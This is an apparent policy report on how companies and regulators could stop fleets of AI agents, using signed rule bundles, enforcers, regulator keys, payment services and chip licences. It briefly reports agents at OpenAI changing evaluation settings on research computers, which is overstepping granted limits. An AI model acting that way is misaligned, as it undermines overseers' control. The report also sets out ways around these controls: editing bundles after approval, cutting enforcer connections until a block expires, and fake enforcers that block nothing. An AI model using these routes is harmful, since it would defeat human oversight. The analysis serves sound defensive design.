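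Losing a key is more likely than leaking it, according to Sigstore. 0029's recovery keys help only partly with a lost key, because they can sign revocations but not new rules. To keep publishing, the company needs a second signing key that its enforcers already accept. Otherwise it has to change the trust root on all 2,000 machines before it can send them new rules. It should keep the two keys in different places, or it could lose both in one fire or break-in.

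A public log doesn't stop a thief from signing a forged bundle, but 0029's enforcers refuse any bundle that isn't in the log, so the thief has to publish it where the company can find it. The company still has to monitor the log. It could run a program that checks each new entry against its list of approved releases and raises an alarm if the entry isn't on it. At 40 payment calls a second, a daily check would be nearly useless, but a check every few seconds could trigger an emergency block before many payments went out.

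These protections all fail if an agent can operate the system that decides what to sign. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers. A company should therefore keep all its agents out of the accounts that approve, sign and publish rules. Agents can still draft rules or look for errors in them, as AI reviewers at Cloudflare check code against the company's engineering standards. A person should then approve the exact bundle that the key will sign, because an agent that could edit the bundle after approval would get a valid signature on its own rules.

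## Dividing control between companies and regulators

The example company may be slow or unwilling to stop its own agents. Suppliers and customers share the loss when payments go astray, so a government may want some control over what the agents do and when they stop. A regulator could require a result, such as a maximum stopping time, or publish rules that every company must load. It could also sign orders that enforcers carry out without waiting for the company.

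### Required results, published rules and signed orders

Suppose a regulator requires companies to be able to stop all payments within 60 seconds of deciding to. OpenAI's 35-second control for its research systems would probably meet this limit. The example fleet could still make up to 2,400 payment calls in those 60 seconds. The company chooses how to meet the limit, so it is the obvious party to hold liable if it fails. But the 60 seconds begin only when the company decides to stop payments, and the regulator can't make that decision. If the managers take a day to decide, the fleet could make almost 3.5 million payment calls without the company breaking the requirement.

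An inspector can test this requirement without understanding the company's software. The inspector arrives unannounced, asks the company to block a dummy tool, sends test calls through a random sample of enforcers, and checks for effects at the service behind the tool. If 20 of the 2,000 enforcers never receive the block, a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance of including at least one, compared with about 40% for a sample of 50. Sampling cannot reveal an agent that the company left off the list it gave the inspector.

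Published rules give the regulator more influence over what agents do. Governments already publish sanctions lists, and banks must refuse payments to the people on them. A regulator could publish similar rules as a signed policy bundle, and the law could require companies to load it within an hour. If the bundle blocked a payment tool, the example fleet could still make up to 144,000 payment calls before that deadline.

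Microsoft's proposal 0029 has most of the parts needed to divide control between companies and regulators, although it gives regulators no role. The regulator would be an ordinary publisher, and each company would add it to the trust root and allow it to write only refusals. Because refusals override permissions, the company's own rules could not cancel them. Microsoft gives no publisher automatic trust, not even its own project, so the law would have to require companies to add the regulator.

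Under this proposal, the company could export the signed manifest for each bundle, the proof that the public log contains it and the lockfile entry, and the inspector could check all three offline. The enforcers' audit records would show which bundles they had loaded. These records would not prove that every agent works behind an enforcer. The company would be liable for failing to load the rules, and the regulator would be responsible for their content. A company that followed a faulty rule would still face angry suppliers, though, and courts or legislators would have to decide whether following the rule was a defence.

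With signed orders, every enforcer accepts instructions signed with the regulator's emergency key. A payment block takes effect at the next poll without anyone at the company having to read or approve it. The regulator can collect signed receipts directly from the enforcers, though an inspector would still have to check the effects. Liability is hardest to settle under this arrangement because the company didn't make the decision and governments are often difficult to sue. Unpaid suppliers could find that nobody owes them anything unless the law provides for compensation in advance.

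| Arrangement | Who can stop the agents | Payment calls after the regulator decides | Who is liable | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required result | The company | No limit until the company decides, then up to 2,400 | The company | An unannounced stopping test |
| Published rules | The company, and the regulator through it | Up to 144,000, with a one-hour deadline | The company for loading, the regulator for content | Signed bundles and loading records |
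| Signed orders | The company or the regulator | Up to 800, polling every 10 to 20 seconds | Unclear unless the law settles it | Receipts, and effects at the services |

### The stop function in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a result. It covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly through a list of uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them in use. An overseer must be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

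Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time, so an inspector would have no number to test against. It does require agents to stop in a safe state, which matters for those that run equipment such as a warehouse's cooling system. The article would cover agents that screened the example company's job applicants, but probably not its payment agents, because paying supplier invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

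No company has to comply yet. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the law firm Cooley, that law was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. The part of the Act that contains Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The EU delayed the requirement partly so that technical standards would be ready before the duties began. Those standards could specify the stopping time that the article lacks.

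### Amodei's plan for frontier models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to be able to give direct orders to the developers of the most capable models, but not to fleets of agents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models.

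Under the system that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a training run inside a company as well as a release, but only through a defined administrative process, which Amodei wants so that decisions are not arbitrary or secretive. In September he also considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

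Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small version of the speed limit. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Delays like these are reasonable for training runs that take months, but even a one-day administrative process is much too slow for a payment block.

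Neither Article 14 nor Amodei's plan calls for signed rules for agent fleets or for enforcers to accept a government's key, and under both the company itself carries out the stop. Two of Amodei's ideas would still suit agent fleets. Evaluators with the same access as employees could find agents that a company had left off its list and that an outside inspector would miss. Parekh also reports that Amodei doesn't want compliance with regulation to protect companies from lawsuits, so a company that had loaded every official rule would still have a reason to look for the dangers those rules overlooked.

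### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already issued one order of this kind, though by letter rather than signed command. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. In it, the government used export control powers to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff.

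Anthropic obeyed the same day, but it couldn't apply the order only to foreign nationals, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* points out. So it switched off both models for everyone. An enforcer has the same limitation when a rule depends on a fact that isn't in the request. If a regulator ordered agents to stop serving customers of a certain nationality, and the company's systems didn't record nationality, its enforcers would have to refuse every customer or none. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that can identify users' nationality.

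The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on 30 June. In exchange, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what technical or policy changes had satisfied the government.

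*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) called the order further evidence that the US needs a more stable regulatory system. The administration has since gone further. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what amounts to a licensing system for AI models, under a framework that the government had not published by mid-October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This approach may have merits for national security, but a government can't use it to run a system of published rules, because companies can't load rules they aren't allowed to read.

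### How drone makers enforced no-fly zones

Drones provide a longer record of a private company's software enforcing official restrictions. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced its geofencing system in 2013. The system compared the drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas, warned the pilot, and blocked takeoff and flight in those areas. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI was working with AirMap, a supplier of airspace data, to add temporary restrictions from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), such as those over stadiums during events.

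The system also allowed exceptions. Pilots with a verified account could unlock some zones themselves but had to apply to DJI for the most restricted ones, according to Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*. DJI was therefore deciding who could fly in sensitive airspace, although no law had given it that job.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own map in the US with the FAA's and began warning pilots about restricted areas instead of blocking their flights. It had made similar changes in the UK and parts of the EU a year earlier. This made the map more official but weakened its enforcement. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* noted that pilots could now dismiss a warning and fly over airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires. The timing was awkward because drones were interfering with the response to the Los Angeles wildfires that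 month, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025).

DJI (2025) gave two main reasons for no longer blocking flights in restricted areas. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, so the operator should have control. And authorities can now detect and trace drones through Remote ID, a signal that identifies the drone. Pilots who want to fly in a restricted area have to ask the FAA for permission instead of DJI, which at least puts the decision with the body that has legal authority to make it. DJI didn't say how many flights its blocks had prevented, so their removal isn't evidence that they were useless.

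DJI could remove the blocks because they were voluntary. A regulator that relied on agent companies to enforce its rules voluntarily could lose that enforcement in one software update. DJI's reasons for removing the blocks are less convincing for agents. A bank that receives a payment request with a valid company credential may not know that an agent sent it, so tracing agents afterwards is harder than tracing drones that broadcast their identity. The money may also be unrecoverable by the time anyone traces the agent.

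No-fly zones are also much easier to write than rules for agents. Every drone can use the same latitude and longitude, but there is no standard way to describe what agents do. A rule that blocks "payments" has to match a tool called "pay supplier" at one company and "close invoice" at another. Regulators would need standard labels for actions, and inspectors would have to check that companies had labelled their tools honestly.

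The way DJI delivered updates would work poorly for urgent rules. A drone received the new map only after its operator connected the app to the internet and clicked "Update". Operators who ignored the message presumably kept the old blocks, which did little harm because DJI was relaxing the rules. But if an authority were closing the airspace over a new wildfire, operators who ignored the message would be a danger.

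### For and against direct orders

Speed is the main argument for letting a regulator sign orders. If the regulator has to write to the example company, and the company takes half an hour to act, the fleet makes 72,000 payment calls before it is stopped. A signed order that enforcers collect by polling every 10 to 20 seconds would let through about 310. At $500 for each misdirected payment, the difference is about $36 million. A mistaken order that held up legitimate payments for two hours would cost $28,800, at ten cents per delayed payment. On these figures, direct orders would be worthwhile even if regulators issued 1,000 mistaken ones for every correct one.

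The calculation overstates the benefit of direct orders. Most payments can wait two hours, but monitoring hospital patients can't. The company will also usually notice its own misdirected payments before a regulator does, and if the regulator needs a day to investigate, saving the last half hour makes little difference. Direct orders are more useful when a company refuses to act or when many companies share the same fault, such as a compromised tool that all their agents use. One order would then reach every fleet in the same form, whereas hundreds of companies might interpret a letter differently and act on it at very different speeds.

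The most serious objection is that a government could abuse such a key to halt the agents of a newspaper or an opposition party. The law could limit the key to refusing certain kinds of action, and enforcers could check those limits themselves through the trust root. They could also prevent secret orders by rejecting any that weren't in a public log. These limits would stop a regulator from making an agent do something, but the regulator could still seriously harm an organisation by blocking its agents from paying its staff.

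Requiring a second signature, for instance from a judge, would make abuse harder but also delay urgent orders. A compromise is to let one signature impose a block for an hour and require two to extend it. If the judge refuses to sign, the example company will have delayed at most 144,000 payments, at a cost of about $14,400.

Expiry dates would force a government to keep justifying its orders. The order to Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a three-day expiry would have required the government to renew it five times, preferably with reasons each time. But an attacker who controlled an agent could exploit expiry by cutting the enforcer's connection, waiting three days and resuming payments when the block expired. An enforcer should therefore drop an expired order only if it has a recent signed message confirming that nobody has renewed it. Otherwise it should keep the block until contact returns.

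A right of appeal is useful only if the company knows what it has done wrong, so an order needs reasons that at least the company and the court can read. Appeals come too late to prevent the initial damage from a mistaken order, but they can end the order sooner and discourage the regulator from repeating the mistake.

When a regulator's order contains a mistake, the damage grows with the number of companies that obey it. An order that crashed enforcers or blocked the wrong tool could stop 1,000 fleets at once, and none of those companies could lift it. The regulator could reduce this risk as a company would, by running emergency drills and releasing orders to a small group first, but it would have to do this on many companies' software.

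The regulator's key would be an unusually attractive target because, even if it could only be used to block actions, a thief could use it to stop payments across a whole industry. Using a separate key for each industry would limit the damage, as would requiring several signers. Enforcers should not need regular heartbeats from the regulator to keep working. Otherwise, an attacker could halt every fleet by taking the regulator's signing service offline, without stealing a key.

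Companies that operate in several countries may receive orders from several regulators. Refusals are easy to combine, because the enforcer can apply all of them. Similarly, Lotz reports that Amodei wants a US federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Combining orders fails when one government requires an action that another forbids, such as handing over an agent's records. An enforcer can't resolve that conflict, and the company may have to run separate fleets under separate rules.

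Even separate fleets would not solve the problem if governments claimed authority over each other's territory. The US order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and in practice it stopped everyone in every country from using the models. If enforcers accepted a regulator's key only for agents operating in that regulator's country, no government could stop all the world's agents with one signature. But companies would have to declare where each agent operated, and some would choose the country with the weakest rules.

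### Agents that run without an enforcer

A signed order affects only agents whose enforcers accept the regulator's key. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The hardware's owner chooses what other software to install, so they can leave out the enforcer or install one that returns receipts but blocks nothing. Signing the order doesn't prevent this, because the owner can also change the program that checks the signature.

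The law could still require an enforcer and punish anyone who ran agents without one. This would probably work for companies with assets and a reputation to lose, but not for criminals. To stop a criminal's agents, a regulator has to act through something the criminal needs but doesn't control, such as rented computers, payment services or specialised chips.

A cloud provider can quickly switch off the machines it rents out, whatever software they run and even if the operator refuses to cooperate. But the provider often can't tell an agent from any other program, so it may have to close the whole account. An operator who expects a shutdown can use a foreign provider or buy hardware instead.

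A payment service can refuse a payment without controlling the computer that requested it or knowing whether the request came from a person, an approved agent or an unregistered agent. Financial regulators already supervise many of these services. An operator whose payment is refused would have to find another service or use cryptocurrency. However, a payment service can't stop an agent from breaking into computers or publishing stolen files, because there is no payment to refuse.

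Researchers have also proposed AI chips that need a renewable licence, which would work like a lease:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique identity and the regulator's public key into the chip.
2. The regulator signs a licence that lets that chip run for a set time or perform a set amount of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature and keeps track of how much of the licence it has used.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner loads a new one.

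The owner can load the licence from a file, so this would work on machines that never connect to the internet. Limiting computation also means the chip doesn't need a clock, which the owner might set back.

Chip licences would be a very slow way to stop an agent. With 30-day licences, a fleet the size of the example company's could make about 104 million payment calls before its chips stopped. One-day licences would reduce this to about 3.5 million, but a fault at the regulator that lasted more than a day would stop every licensed chip, including those used to forecast the weather or analyse medical scans. Chips sold before the requirement began would run without a licence, and a skilled owner might be able to disable the licence check in newer ones. Many smaller open-weight models also run on ordinary computers, which nobody has proposed to license in this way.

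| Control | What it can stop | How quickly | How an operator could avoid it | What else it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Anything on its machines | Usually within minutes | Own hardware or a foreign provider | The customer's other programs |
| Payment service | Payments through that service | At the next payment | Another service or cryptocurrency | Payments by people on the same account |
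| Chip licence | Anything on that chip | When the licence runs out | Older chips, ordinary computers or tampering | All other work on the chip |

The payment service is the best place to act on misdirected payments because it can respond immediately, with the least disruption to other work, and without having to find the agent. Chip licences are better suited to limiting who can train or run very large models over months, which is the kind of decision Amodei's plan concerns.
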